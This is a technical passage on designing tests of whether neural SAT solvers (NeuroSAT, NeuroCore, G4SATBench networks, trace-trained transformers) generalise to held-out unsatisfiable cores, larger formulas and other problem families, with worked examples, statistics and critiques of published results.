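In a graph with a point for each of PP(3,2)'s six variables and a line for each "not both" clause, the six lines form two triangles, one for each hole. Each of the three pigeon clauses joins a point in one triangle to a point in the other. These clauses require at least three true variables, one for each pigeon, but each triangle allows at most one, so the two triangles allow only two.

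For the decoy, arrange six variables v₁ to v₆ in a ring. Neighbours in the ring share a "not both" clause, and the pigeon clauses join opposite points:

(v₁ ∨ v₄) ∧ (v₂ ∨ v₅) ∧ (v₃ ∨ v₆)

(¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₂) ∧ (¬v₂ ∨ ¬v₃) ∧ (¬v₃ ∨ ¬v₄)

(¬v₄ ∨ ¬v₅) ∧ (¬v₅ ∨ ¬v₆) ∧ (¬v₆ ∨ ¬v₁)

Setting v₁, v₃ and v₅ to true and the others to false satisfies the formula. Each pigeon clause contains one odd-numbered variable, so all three hold. Each "not both" clause joins an odd-numbered variable to an even-numbered one, which is false, so these hold too. A ring of six variables can have three true with no two adjacent, but two triangles can have at most two.

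The WL colouring is short enough to do by hand for both formulas at once. At the start, all literals share one colour and all clauses another. In the first round, the positive literals separate from the negated ones, because a positive literal occurs in one clause and a negated literal in two. The clauses stay together, since each has two literals of the same starting colour. In the second round, the pigeon clauses, which contain two positive literals, separate from the "not both" clauses, which contain two negated ones. Both formulas now have these four groups:

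| Nodes | In PP(3,2) | In the ring | Neighbours of each node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive literals | 6 | 6 | one pigeon clause and its own negation |
| Negated literals | 6 | 6 | two "not both" clauses and its own negation |
| Pigeon clauses | 3 | 3 | two positive literals |
| "Not both" clauses | 6 | 6 | two negated literals |

All nodes in a group have the same kinds of neighbours, so the third round splits no group and the colouring stops. Both formulas have the same number of nodes of each colour, so a standard graph network must give the same answer for both when it processes each one separately. The pair of formulas by Cardillo and colleagues uses the same contrast between one ring and two triangles.

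Adding one clause to each formula can make the two distinguishable by colouring. Suppose PP(3,2) gains (a₁ ∨ d) and the ring gains (v₁ ∨ d), where d is a new variable. The clause marks one point in each drawing. The marked point's two neighbours are joined to each other in PP(3,2), where all three points form a triangle, but not in the ring, where the neighbours are v₂ and v₆. A few more rounds of colouring detect this difference. In a full-size formula, the random clauses mark every variable in this way.

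To build a test pair, the experimenter can start from the ring, add random clauses until the formula becomes unsatisfiable, then flip a literal in the last clause to make the formula satisfiable again, as in SR(n). Replacing the ring's (¬v₃ ∨ ¬v₄) and (¬v₆ ∨ ¬v₁) with (¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₃) and (¬v₄ ∨ ¬v₆) turns the ring back into two triangles and gives the unsatisfiable partner. Both formulas have the same clause lengths, and each literal occurs the same number of times in both, which removes the small leak from sign balance in SR(n). The experimenter should still run the WL test on each pair and discard any that a graph network cannot distinguish.

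PP(4,3) has a decoy of the same type. Its variables v₁ to v₁₂ form a ring, with a "not both" clause for each pair of neighbours and six more for the pairs 1–6, 3–8, 5–10, 7–12, 2–9 and 4–11. The pigeon clauses are (v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ v₃), (v₄ ∨ v₅ ∨ v₆) and so on. Setting the odd-numbered variables to true and the rest to false satisfies every clause.

Abboud and colleagues ran the closest published experiment with decoys. For a second dataset, CEXP, they generated 600 pairs like those in EXP and altered the satisfiable formula in 300 of them. Each altered formula differs from its unsatisfiable partner only by a few extra edges, which the WL test can detect. The dataset therefore has nearly identical structures with opposite labels.

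Their graph network with fully random starting vectors stayed below 60% on the altered pairs and reached 91% on the others. With half of each vector random and half fixed, it was perfect on both. So a graph network can learn to reject close decoys if its training data includes similar ones. The experiment does not show how a network never trained on decoys would respond to them.

### What each kind of network would answer

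Suppose an experimenter retrains NeuroUNSAT on its original three cores and tests it on four new structures, each placed among random clauses. The table gives the answers we would expect from four possible networks. "Stored cores" detects only exact copies of the three training cores. "Surroundings" uses a shortcut, reacting to variables whose clauses look like those of a core variable, regardless of how those clauses connect. "Mixture" has learned unit propagation but memorised PP(3,2) and R. "General" has learned a refutation procedure strong enough to refute R.

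| Structure in the formula | Correct answer | Stored cores | Surroundings | Mixture | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three variables | unsat | sat | uncertain | unsat | unsat |
| Q | unsat | sat | unsat | sat | unsat |
| PP(4,3) | unsat | sat | probably unsat | sat | depends on its strength |
| Six-variable ring | sat | sat | unsat | sat | sat |

No single row shows which method the network uses, because a network using the shortcut passes the test with Q and one using stored cores passes the test with the ring. Only a network using the general procedure passes both. The chain then helps to distinguish a mixture of methods from pure storage.

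Real networks will give less clear-cut results, because training does not determine how a detector responds to inputs it has never seen. A detector for R might also respond weakly to Q. The strength of the votes is therefore worth recording along with the answers. If the vote on Q is halfway between the votes on R and on a satisfiable formula, the network has probably stored an approximate shape.

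### When the new core is simply harder

A network can fail on a new core such as PP(4,3) because the core is unfamiliar or because it is difficult. A solver that guesses and propagates needs one branch to refute PP(2,1), two for PP(3,2) and six for PP(4,3). A network with a sound but limited procedure could refute PP(3,2) by following chains of implications and still fail on PP(4,3), where the pigeon clauses have three literals and simple chains are not enough. It would get the same score as a network that had memorised PP(3,2).

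One control is to train a second network with the held-out core included in its training data. If this network fails too, the core may be too hard for the architecture, the number of rounds or the amount of training, and the first network's failure is no evidence of memorisation. If it succeeds, those explanations become unlikely, but the second network may have stored the core, which can be much easier than refuting it. The first network may therefore still have a general procedure that is too weak for this core.

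Matching the difficulty solves that problem. Q and R both have eight three-literal clauses, and both take a solver exactly four branches, so difficulty is a poor explanation if a network handles R but not Q. It is better still to train one network on R and test it on Q, then train another on Q and test it on R. If both fail on the unseen core, a difference in difficulty cannot explain both failures.

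For chains, the held-out lengths should lie between the training lengths. If a network trains on chains of 2, 4, 6 and 8 variables, then fails at 5 but succeeds at 6, greater difficulty does not explain the failure. Testing beyond 8 is also useful, but it measures the ability to handle longer arguments as well as new ones.

Passing a WL check does not guarantee that a network can learn the distinction. Abboud and colleagues tested PPGN, a network that can in theory separate the formulas in each EXP pair. It still scored 50%, and adjusting its training settings did not help. They suspect that it needed far more training formulas. An experimenter who ran only PPGN might have mistaken a training problem for a limit of the architecture.

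### Three cores are three observations

A generator can surround one core with random clauses in thousands of ways, but every resulting formula contains the same contradiction. The network will therefore get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, depending on whether it has a detector for that core. Thousands of formulas built on three cores amount to only three observations of how the network handles new cores.

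This has a large effect on confidence intervals. Suppose a network is right on 1,000 unsatisfiable formulas for each of three held-out cores. If it could refute a fraction p of all cores that the generator might produce, it would succeed on three out of three with probability p³. The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the value of p at which this probability is 2.5%:

$$p^3 = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.29$$

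Counting each formula as a separate observation changes the exponent from 3 to 3,000 and gives a lower end of 99.9%. The table shows the same comparison for two other results, again with 1,000 formulas per core and each core either always or never refuted.

| Cores refuted | Interval if each formula counts | Interval if each core counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 99.9% to 100% | 29% to 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 69.1% to 70.9% | 35% to 93% |
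| 36 of 36 | 99.99% to 100% | 90% to 100% |

To support the claim that a network refutes at least 90% of new cores, the experiment needs 36 held-out cores, and the network must refute all of them. No number of additional formulas with the same three cores would be enough.

In practice, results for one core will not be all right or all wrong. If the test has k cores with m formulas each, and ρ measures how strongly results for the same core agree (0 for no more than chance, 1 for completely), the number of effectively independent observations is

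$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With three cores, 1,000 formulas each and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is about six. The simplest way to allow for the dependence is to calculate one accuracy per core and treat these accuracies as the data. Alternatively, a program can repeatedly resample whole cores, with all their formulas, and record how much the average accuracy varies.

A network can also succeed or fail on related cores together. For example, one that learns unit propagation will probably handle chains of 3, 5 and 7 variables. A test set therefore needs several families as well as many cores, and the results should include an average for each family. The intervals apply only to the kinds of core that the generator produces. A network that refutes every core made by clause splitting might still fail on all relatives of R.

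Results also vary between training runs. If only one of five networks trained from different random starting weights generalises to new cores, the architecture and data allow a network to learn a general procedure but do not reliably lead to one.

### NeuroCore: varied cores from real problems

Selsam and Bjørner trained a network on far more varied cores, but for a different task. Their network, NeuroCore, predicts which variables belong to a core in order to guide conventional solvers. It is a simplified NeuroSAT with vectors of 80 numbers, four rounds instead of 26, and no LSTMs.

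The international SAT competitions had together provided only about a thousand unsatisfiable problems, too few for training. Selsam and Bjørner therefore put the competition problems up to 2017 into a queue, along with a few hundred hard scheduling problems, and ran the solver Z3 on each for up to 60 seconds. If Z3 proved a problem unsatisfiable, another program traced the proof back to the clauses it had used, and the variables in those clauses became the label. If Z3 ran out of time, the researchers split the problem in two by setting a variable to true in one copy and false in the other, and put both back into the queue.

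The resulting 150,000 labelled problems contain fewer than 150,000 independent cores. Selsam and Bjørner point out that both halves of a split problem have the same core if the split variable is irrelevant to the contradiction. Their training set is much more varied than NeuroUNSAT's, but its effective size depends on the number of original problems and is probably far smaller than the number of examples.

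The main test used the 400 problems of the 2018 competition, none of which were in the training data. They came from many fields, such as timetabling, Bitcoin mining and checking floating-point arithmetic. Every 100 seconds, the modified MiniSat replaced its own scores for the variables with NeuroCore's predictions.

Most of MiniSat's 10% gain was on satisfiable problems, where the number solved rose from 109 to 125. On unsatisfiable problems, it rose only from 78 to 80. This is odd for a network that predicts unsat cores, because satisfiable problems have none.

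In a control experiment, Selsam and Bjørner gave Glucose random scores in place of NeuroCore's predictions, and it solved just as many of the 2018 problems. Periodically interrupting the solver and making it concentrate on other variables was apparently enough to produce the gain. Selsam and Bjørner had reported in an earlier version that random scores were disastrous, but a programming error had caused the solver to reset its scores at every decision. The corrected result means that the three solvers' gains on competition problems are not evidence that the predictions are useful.

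Glucose's 20% gain on the hard scheduling problems did depend on the predictions, since with random scores it solved 2.5% fewer of them than on its own. But the training set contained easier subproblems of these same problems. There was therefore clear evidence that the predictions helped only where the test contradictions were related to training ones, which suggests that the network had learned the recurring patterns of particular sources. This is not proof, because the solver's results only indirectly measure how well the network predicts cores.

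In an earlier trial that more closely resembles the NeuroUNSAT experiment, the same network architecture learned to predict cores for graph-colouring problems with tiny cores, produced by an artificial generator. It predicted these cores so accurately that Z3 needed only a small fraction of the clauses to find the contradiction, which made Z3 faster by almost any factor. Selsam and Bjørner warn that a general core predictor is much harder to learn than one for a generator whose problems "may all have similar cores".

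*SATformer* trains on both the satisfiability label and the core, and estimates how much each clause contributes to the contradiction. It reportedly outperforms NeuroSAT as a classifier. It also cut solving time on circuit-equivalence problems by an average of 21% for one solver and 8% for another. Given the NeuroCore results, any such speed-up needs a comparison with random scores before it can be taken as evidence of what the network has learned.

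### High accuracy at predicting core variables

Li, Guo and Si (2023), in *G4SATBench*, measured core prediction directly by having graph networks label every variable of an unsatisfiable formula as inside or outside the core. They trained seven networks on each of seven kinds of formula, with 80,000 pairs per training set and 10,000 per test set. The figures below are for medium-sized formulas, mostly with 40 to 200 variables.

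| Kind of formula | Range of accuracy over the seven networks |
|---|---|
| SR | 88.1% to 90.1% |
| Random, three literals per clause | 99.65% for all seven |
| Artificial, variables in communities | 85.68% to 85.73% |
| Artificial, some variables much more frequent | 87.4% to 88.5% |
| Cliques in graphs | 99.96% to 99.98% |
| Dominating sets in graphs | 97.89% to 97.90% |
| Vertex covers in graphs | 99.09% to 99.10% |

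Li and colleagues do not report how accurate a constant answer would be, and these accuracies need to be compared with that baseline. In random formulas with three literals per clause, almost every core contains every variable, so answering "inside" for every variable is nearly always right. Seven different networks have the same accuracy of 99.65%, probably because they all give that answer. The tiny ranges in accuracy for cliques, dominating sets and vertex covers suggest that the networks give a constant answer there too.

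The SR formulas are more informative. In *Unsat Core Prediction*, they average 120 variables, 99 of them in the core, so always answering "inside" would be right about 83% of the time. The best network is clearly better, at 90.1%. The networks' accuracies also differ by two percentage points, as we would expect if some had learned more than others.

Li and colleagues tested two of the networks on datasets not used in training. Both remained accurate on all of them except the formulas with communities, where most variables are outside the core, whereas in the other datasets most are inside. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to this difference, but it also makes the successes weaker evidence of generalisation. A network that always predicted "inside" would show the same pattern without having learned anything about contradictions. The transfer tests also used only one random seed, compared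 with three for the main results.

A fairer measure would average the accuracy on core variables with the accuracy on other variables, so that giving every variable the same answer scores 50%. It should leave out formulas whose core contains every variable, because they have no other variables to distinguish from the core. Using this measure on held-out cores would show whether a network can locate an unfamiliar contradiction.

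### Why locating a core is easier than refuting a formula

A network that locates unfamiliar cores has not necessarily learned to refute formulas. Core prediction assumes that the formula is unsatisfiable, so neither NeuroCore nor the networks of Li and colleagues have to decide whether a contradiction exists. Given a formula with the six-variable ring, such a network would still rank the variables, and it might put v₁ to v₆ at the top because they form a dense group. That ranking would do little harm if it were used to guide a solver, but it would be wrong as a refutation.

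Small errors also matter more in a refutation. Suppose PP(3,2) is hidden in a 40-variable formula, and a network labels every variable correctly except c₂, one of the core's six variables, which it misses. Its accuracy is 97.5% (39 of 40 variables), but the core it identifies contains no contradiction, because the clauses that use only the other five variables can all be satisfied, for instance by setting a₁ and b₂ to true and the rest to false.

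Even a perfect prediction of the core doesn't help the solver when the core includes every variable, as it does in most random three-literal formulas. The solver must still show that no assignment satisfies the clauses. In Selsam and Bjørner's colouring trial, Z3 did this part. It tried to refute the clauses that the network ranked highest, and if they were satisfiable, it received twice as many and tried again.

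## Testing on larger formulas and on other kinds of problem

Testing on held-out cores changes the contradiction inside a formula but not the formula's size or source. An experimenter can vary these too, by testing a network on formulas larger than any in its training set or on formulas that encode a different kind of problem.

Success on larger formulas is, by itself, weak evidence that a solver is general, because methods that are not general can also succeed. The three-leaf decision tree of Xu and colleagues still did better than guessing on formulas six times as large as those it was trained on. A detector for stored unsatisfiable cores can also succeed, because adding clauses to a formula leaves its existing cores unchanged.

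Success on larger formulas is evidence that a network is not relying on stored patterns only if those formulas do not contain the training patterns. Large SR(n) formulas meet this condition, since their contradictions usually involve most of the variables. Success on larger formulas is evidence against a shortcut based on summary statistics if the network has to produce a satisfying assignment, because such statistics cannot supply one. Testing on a different problem family can also expose a shortcut, because a statistic that predicts satisfiability in one family often fails in another.

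### A matrix of training and test sources

The clearest design is a matrix with one row for each training source and one column for each test source. The experimenter trains a separate network for each row, with the same number of formulas and the same settings, and tests it on every column. The diagonal gives the usual test accuracy. Dividing by the diagonal makes the other cells easier to compare:

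$$R_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}-0.5}{A_{jj}-0.5}$$

Here A_ij is the accuracy of the network trained on source i and tested on source j, with balanced labels. R is 1 if that network does as well as one trained on source j, and 0 if it does no better than chance. The SimpleLogic results of Zhang and colleagues form a small matrix of this kind. On problems that need six steps of inference, the network trained on Rule-Priority problems scored 57.3% on Label-Priority problems, while the network trained on Label-Priority problems scored 99.0%, so R is 0.15. In the other direction, R is 0.42.

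If a whole column is low, including its diagonal cell, the test source is hard for this type of network. If a row is low everywhere except on the diagonal, the network learned something specific to its training source. Each formula size should have its own row and column, because moving from 40-variable SR formulas to 100-variable colouring formulas changes both the size and the kind of problem.

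Rows for networks trained on all sources but one are also worth adding. Each family then counts as a single observation, as each core did earlier.

### Difficulty, rounds and training data

A low score away from the diagonal has at least three possible explanations. The test formulas may be harder, the network may need more rounds, or what it learned may depend on its training source.

To measure difficulty, the experimenter can run a conventional solver on the same formulas and record how much work each one takes. For a network that searches for assignments, the number of flips in a local search is a natural measure. Suppose that, among formulas that take about 1,000 flips, a network solves 80% of the SR formulas but only 30% of the colouring formulas. The colouring formulas are no harder by this measure, so the gap needs another explanation. Formulas that are hard for a solver may be easy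 for a network, and vice versa, so the experimenter should also check the diagonal cell, where the network is trained and tested on colouring formulas. If it solves them, the architecture is able to solve that kind of problem.

If a network uses the same weights in every round, the experimenter can easily vary the number of rounds, doubling it until the score stops rising. If the network produces assignments, a program can check them after every round and stop when one satisfies the formula. If it gives only a label, the output doesn't show which round to trust, so the experimenter has to choose the number of rounds using separate validation formulas. Picking the best round on the test set inflates the score.

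### NeuroSAT on 200 variables and on graph problems

Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT only on SR formulas with at most 40 variables, then tested it on larger formulas and on other kinds of problem. They counted a satisfiable formula as solved if they could recover a satisfying assignment from NeuroSAT's internal vectors. It solved 70% of the satisfiable formulas in SR(40). On SR(200), it solved under 10% when run for the 26 rounds used in training and 25% when run for four times as many. It continued to find solutions to harder formulas after hundreds or even thousands of rounds.

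The improvement from extra rounds is good evidence that NeuroSAT learned a step that remains useful when repeated far more often than in training. Luck can't explain its solutions, because a 200-variable formula has 2²⁰⁰ possible assignments. Memorised formulas can't explain them either, and detecting small contradictions, as NeuroUNSAT does, wouldn't help find an assignment.

The remaining drop, from 70% to 25%, is harder to interpret because larger SR formulas are much harder even for MiniSat. A search method that worked the same way at every size would also solve fewer of them within a fixed number of steps.

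For the test on other problems, Selsam and colleagues generated 100 graphs from each of six random-graph models, with ten nodes and 17 edges on average. They wrote 12 questions about each graph as SAT formulas. Three were about whether the nodes could be coloured with k colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour, for k from 3 to 5. The others were about cliques (sets of nodes that are all joined to each other), dominating sets (sets of nodes such that every node outside the set is joined to one inside it) and vertex covers (sets of nodes that include at least one end of every edge).

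These formulas are very different from SR formulas. In the usual encoding of three-colouring, each node contributes one clause, such as "node 1 is red, green or blue", and each edge contributes three, such as "nodes 1 and 2 are not both red". A graph with ten nodes and 17 edges therefore gives ten clauses with three literals and 51 with two, so about 84% of its clauses have two literals, compared with 12% in SR(n). Across all the graph problems, the formulas averaged more than two and a half times as many clauses as those in SR(40).

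Selsam and colleagues ran NeuroSAT for 512 rounds and solved 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable formulas. They had removed the other 2,312 formulas, which were unsatisfiable, so this figure measures how often the network finds a solution, not how well it decides satisfiability. A network that always answered "satisfiable" would have labelled every remaining formula correctly, so the result is informative only because solving a formula required finding a satisfying assignment.

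A local search program would also pass this test. If the 2,312 formulas had stayed in the test and NeuroSAT had labelled them all "unsatisfiable" because it found no solution, it would have scored about 90%. That score would not have been evidence that it could prove a formula unsatisfiable.

The 4,888 formulas are also far from independent. They come from only 600 graphs, and the questions about a graph are related, since a graph that can be coloured with three colours can also be coloured with four or five. In one example from Selsam and colleagues, the graph needs five colours, its largest clique has three nodes, its smallest dominating set has three and its smallest vertex cover has six. Five of its 12 formulas are satisfiable.

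For comparison, they ran Survey Propagation, a hand-designed message-passing algorithm, which solved none of these formulas on its own. This is good evidence that NeuroSAT does not just imitate Survey Propagation. It is only weak evidence that the formulas are hard, because the algorithm has trouble converging on small formulas, whose graphs contain short loops, as Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026). An ordinary local search would have been a better measure of difficulty.

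### G4SATBench: seven generators at three sizes

Li and colleagues designed their benchmark, G4SATBench, to compare graph networks under the same conditions. Its seven generators fall into three groups:

- **Random formulas.** One generator is SR(n). The other produces formulas with three literals per clause, close to the ratio where half are satisfiable.
- **Artificial formulas with industrial features.** In one kind, the variables form communities, and most clauses stay within a community. In the other, some variables are much more frequent than others, and related variables tend to share clauses.
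- **Graph problems.** These ask for cliques, dominating sets or vertex covers in random graphs. Li and colleagues set the edge probabilities so that the answer is often in doubt.

Each generator has easy, medium and hard levels, which differ in formula size. Easy SR formulas have 10 to 40 variables, medium ones 40 to 200 and hard ones 200 to 400. The hard level has test formulas but no training set, so it has no diagonal cells.

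The table gives the average number of variables and NeuroSAT's accuracy when it was trained and tested on formulas from the same generator and level. The last column shows the share of satisfiable medium formulas solved by a version that Li and colleagues trained to produce assignments instead of labels.

| Kind of formula | Variables (easy / medium / hard) | Label accuracy, easy | Label accuracy, medium | Solved, medium |
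|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 25 / 118 / 300 | 96.0% | 78.0% | 37.3% |
| Random, three literals | 25 / 120 / 250 | 96.3% | 84.9% | 41.6% |
| Communities | 32 / 120 / 300 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 70.8% |
| Some variables frequent | 25 / 119 / 250 | 96.6% | 96.8% | 71.0% |
| Cliques | 35 / 70 / 113 | 97.9% | 89.4% | 32.5% |
| Dominating sets | 42 / 91 / 137 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 96.2% |
| Vertex covers | 45 / 107 / 190 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

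Mojžíšek and colleagues point out that the 96.0% on easy SR formulas and the 85% that NeuroSAT originally achieved come from tests on formulas of different sizes. Selsam and colleagues tested only on formulas with exactly 40 variables, while the easy level also includes smaller, easier ones.

The community formulas probably have a leak. The generator appears to use a single clause length for each formula, either four or five literals, with 13 to 15 clauses per variable. A four-literal clause rules out one sixteenth of all assignments. With random signs, the expected number of satisfying assignments for n variables is therefore at most

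$$2^n\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^{13n} \approx 0.864^n$$

With four-literal clauses and 120 variables, the expected number of satisfying assignments is about 0.00000002, so practically every such formula is unsatisfiable. With five-literal clauses, the expected number is at least 1.24ⁿ for n variables, or about 200 billion for 120, and most of these formulas are probably satisfiable. If so, a classifier could get most labels right from clause length alone.

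This would explain why accuracy on community formulas does not fall as they grow, and why networks label 99.6% of formulas correctly but solve only 70.8% of the satisfiable ones. A network that solved 70.8% of satisfiable formulas and called everything else unsatisfiable would label only about 85% correctly. The networks were trained for different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive, but the simple baseline classifier recommended earlier would quickly show whether this explanation is right.

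#### Transfer between the generators

Li and colleagues tested transfer with NeuroSAT and GGNN, a graph network with one node per variable. When predicting labels, both did poorly in most cases on formulas from generators they had not been trained on. Networks trained on SR formulas transferred better. This is what we would expect if training on the other generators encouraged shortcuts, because SR pairs are the only data in the benchmark designed to prevent the network from using counts.

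Both networks were also less accurate on formulas larger than those in training, and relatively better on smaller ones. Each test used only one random seed, so small differences between cells may be due to chance.

NeuroSAT transferred better when it had to find assignments. At the easy level, networks trained on either kind of random formula or either kind of artificial formula did well on formulas from other generators, but networks trained on a graph problem did not. Difficulty does not explain these failures, since other networks could solve the same test formulas. Li and colleagues suggest that the graph-problem networks relied on structures peculiar to those problems. At the medium level, transfer was limited for all the generators, but low scores are harder to interpret because finding assignments is much harder.

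Two of the seven generators, those for clique and vertex-cover problems, are related. If a set of nodes touches every edge of a graph, no edge joins two of the remaining nodes, so those nodes form a clique in the complement graph, which has edges exactly where the original has none. Li and colleagues use this complement when generating the vertex-cover problems. Although the encodings differ, transferring between these two problems is a smaller change for a network than transferring from cliques to SR formulas.

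#### Conventional solvers on the same formulas

Li and colleagues also ran two conventional solvers, the local search solver Sparrow and the complete solver CaDiCaL, on the easy and medium formulas. Both solved every satisfiable formula, taking at most 0.043 seconds on average for any generator. The networks therefore failed on some formulas that practical methods can solve.

When limited to 32 flips to match NeuroSAT's 32 rounds, Sparrow solved only 1.6% of satisfiable medium SR formulas, compared with NeuroSAT's 37.3%. This comparison is unfair to Sparrow because a flip changes only one variable, while a round can change them all. In data generated by Mojžíšek and colleagues, random assignments to 100-variable SR formulas violate about 51 clauses, which 32 flips will rarely repair. Without the limit, Sparrow took about 0.013 seconds per formula, so the difference in time was tiny.

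### Running longer or training on larger formulas

More rounds helped NeuroSAT on SR(200), but Selsam and colleagues did not train a second network on larger formulas. Mojžíšek and colleagues trained two versions of a simplified network that outputs assignments, one on SR formulas with up to 40 variables and the other on SR formulas with up to 100. In testing, both ran for at most 100 rounds and stopped early if they found a solution.

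| Test formulas | Solved after training on up to 40 variables | Solved after training on up to 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| SR, 40 variables | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| SR, 100 variables | 48.3% | 58.7% |
| SR, 200 variables | 17.0% | 68.2% |
| SR, 400 variables | 3.0% | 36.5% |
| Random three-literal, 100 variables | 52.8% | not tested |
| Random three-literal, 200 variables | 17.1% | not tested |

At 400 variables, the version trained on smaller formulas solved 3.0% of the satisfiable formulas, while the other version solved 36.5%. The source, architecture and limit on rounds were the same for both, so difficulty alone can't explain the first version's failure. What it had learned depended on the formula sizes in its training set.

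The 68.2% at 200 variables may be unreliable, because it is higher than the same network's 58.7% at 100 variables, and larger SR formulas are normally harder. Chance variation between test sets may have contributed. Repeating the experiment with several training seeds would help to check the result. The large difference at 400 variables does not depend on this figure.

Allowing more than 100 rounds would probably not have closed the gap. The version trained on formulas with up to 40 variables solved few of the 400-variable formulas, and those took a median of 34 rounds, well below the limit. It might still have solved some of the others with more rounds.

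Mojžíšek and colleagues also report a "decision accuracy", which looks better than the share solved. They count every formula without a found solution as unsatisfiable, so unsatisfiable formulas are always correct. If half the formulas are satisfiable and the network solves a fraction s of these, decision accuracy is

$$\frac{1+s}{2}$$

A network that solves nothing therefore scores 50%, and the 3.0% of solved formulas at 400 variables becomes a decision accuracy of 51.5%.

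Restarting the network is another way to use more computation. Their network begins with random vectors, so a new start can lead to a different assignment, whereas NeuroSAT starts from fixed vectors and would repeat the same run. On 40-variable SR formulas, going from one run of 25 rounds to five runs of 125 rounds each raised decision accuracy from 84% to 93%, which corresponds to solving 86% of the satisfiable formulas instead of 68%. Restarts are a legitimate part of a search method, but any conventional solver in the comparison should also be allowed to restart.

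In a further experiment, Mojžíšek and colleagues fixed the variables about which a related network was most confident, let unit propagation fill in others and backtracked if this failed. Decision accuracy at 200 variables rose from 58.0% to 67.5%, so the share of satisfiable formulas solved rose from 16% to 35%. But unit propagation and backtracking can solve formulas without a network. Running the same search with random confidence values, as Selsam and Bjørner did with random scores for NeuroCore, could show how much the network contributed.

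### Random problems near the threshold

Formulas with three literals per clause (3-SAT) may be too easy a test even when they are large. Skenderi and colleagues compared graph networks with classical algorithms on random 3-SAT formulas and on random formulas with four literals per clause (4-SAT). Large random formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at a threshold of 4.267 clauses per variable for 3-SAT and 9.931 for 4-SAT. Known algorithms can find solutions quite close to the 3-SAT threshold. For 4-SAT, they fail noticeably further below the threshold, where the solutions form many separate clusters.

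Skenderi and colleagues trained separate networks for each problem on formulas with 16 to 256 variables, using 3 to 5 clauses per variable for 3-SAT and 8 to 10 for 4-SAT. They tested QuerySAT and a version of NeuroSAT trained to produce assignments. In every round, QuerySAT proposes an assignment and receives a measure of how badly that assignment violates the clauses, so part of the checking is built in.

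The classical methods included simulated annealing and Focused Metropolis Search, which picks a random variable from a random violated clause. It flips the variable if this does not increase the number of violated clauses, and otherwise flips it with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows.

NeuroSAT did much worse on larger formulas when tested with a fixed 32 rounds than with 512. Skenderi and colleagues settled on two rounds per variable, or 2,048 for a formula with 1,024 variables, so a fixed short run cannot explain the results below.

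| Method | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | 3-SAT limit | 4-SAT limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% | 3.8 | at most about 8.1 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis Search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 4.2 | 9.8 |

The percentages are for satisfiable formulas of up to 256 variables, the sizes in the training set. Each limit is an estimate of the highest ratio at which a method still solves typical formulas as they become very large. Skenderi and colleagues estimated the limits by plotting the success rate against the ratio for several formula sizes. The success rate should rise with size below the limit and fall with size above it, so the curves cross near the limit.

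NeuroSAT scored 47.5% on 4-SAT after training on 4-SAT formulas of the same sizes, so the low score is not a failure of transfer. At least 95.2% of the test formulas were solvable, since Focused Metropolis Search found solutions to that many. With this architecture and training, NeuroSAT had learned a weaker search. If the 4-SAT results had covered only models trained on 3-SAT, a reader might have blamed low scores on the change from three literals to four.

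When formulas grew from 256 to 1,024 variables, the networks' success rates fell, while those of the classical algorithms remained stable. A shorter running time does not explain NeuroSAT's drop, since it took 14.6 seconds on average on 1,024-variable 3-SAT formulas with 4.1 clauses per variable, compared with 1.8 for Focused Metropolis Search. Skenderi and colleagues describe training as practical only up to 256 variables, so there is no network trained on 1,024 variables to compare with. It is therefore unclear whether larger training formulas would help, as they did for Mojžíšek and colleagues.

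All the percentages may be slightly too high, because Skenderi and colleagues counted a formula as satisfiable only if one of their algorithms solved it. Most of the solutions came from a very long run of Focused Metropolis Search, and the total leaves out any satisfiable formulas that none of the algorithms solved. These missing formulas can't explain the gap between the networks and the best classical method, which is too large.

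### A transformer trained on a solver's steps

A network can also learn from worked solutions. Pan and colleagues trained transformers on 3-SAT formulas, each followed by a record, or trace, of a solver's guesses, unit propagations and backtracking. Each transformer had to produce its own trace before answering "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". They trained one set of models on formulas with 6 to 10 variables and another on formulas with 11 to 15.

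They generated formulas in three ways, all with 4.1 to 4.4 clauses per variable. "Marginal" data consist of pairs like those in SR(n). "Random" data have no such pairs, and "skewed" data favour some variables and signs over others. The table gives the results for formulas with 11 to 15 variables. In each cell, the first figure is the share of correct answers and the second is the share of traces in which every step followed the rules.

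| Trained on | Tested on marginal | Tested on random | Tested on skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 99.8% / 98.7% | 99.1% / 98.6% | 99.4% / 97.0% |
| Random | 99.9% / 97.6% | 99.8% / 98.0% | 99.7% / 96.0% |
| Skewed | 99.8% / 86.1% | 99.6% / 91.7% | 99.5% / 91.5% |

The answers transferred almost perfectly. This is strong evidence against a shortcut that works for only one generator, especially for the models that could distinguish marginal pairs without ever having trained on them. Unlike the graph problems that NeuroSAT solved, this test also included unsatisfiable formulas, but it covers a narrower range because all three generators produce small random 3-SAT formulas at nearly the same ratio.

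Checking the traces reveals a difference that checking the answers alone would miss. The model trained on skewed data answered 99.8% of marginal formulas correctly, but only 86.1% of its traces were valid, so for at least 13.7% of the formulas it reached the right answer through a trace with an error in it.

Accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables than those in training. The model trained on 6 to 10 variables failed at sizes where the models trained on 11 to 15 variables were almost perfect, so the architecture can handle those sizes. Unfamiliar variable names did not cause the drop, because the shuffled numbering in the training data used all 20 names.

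Longer texts are a more likely cause. A 10-variable formula takes up to 176 tokens and a 20-variable formula at least 328, before the trace begins. The model therefore has to look up clauses at distances that did not occur in training. Pan and colleagues also count an answer as wrong if the trace runs out of space, which can push accuracy below 50%. Recording these cases separately would show how often the model made a logical mistake and how often it failed to finish.

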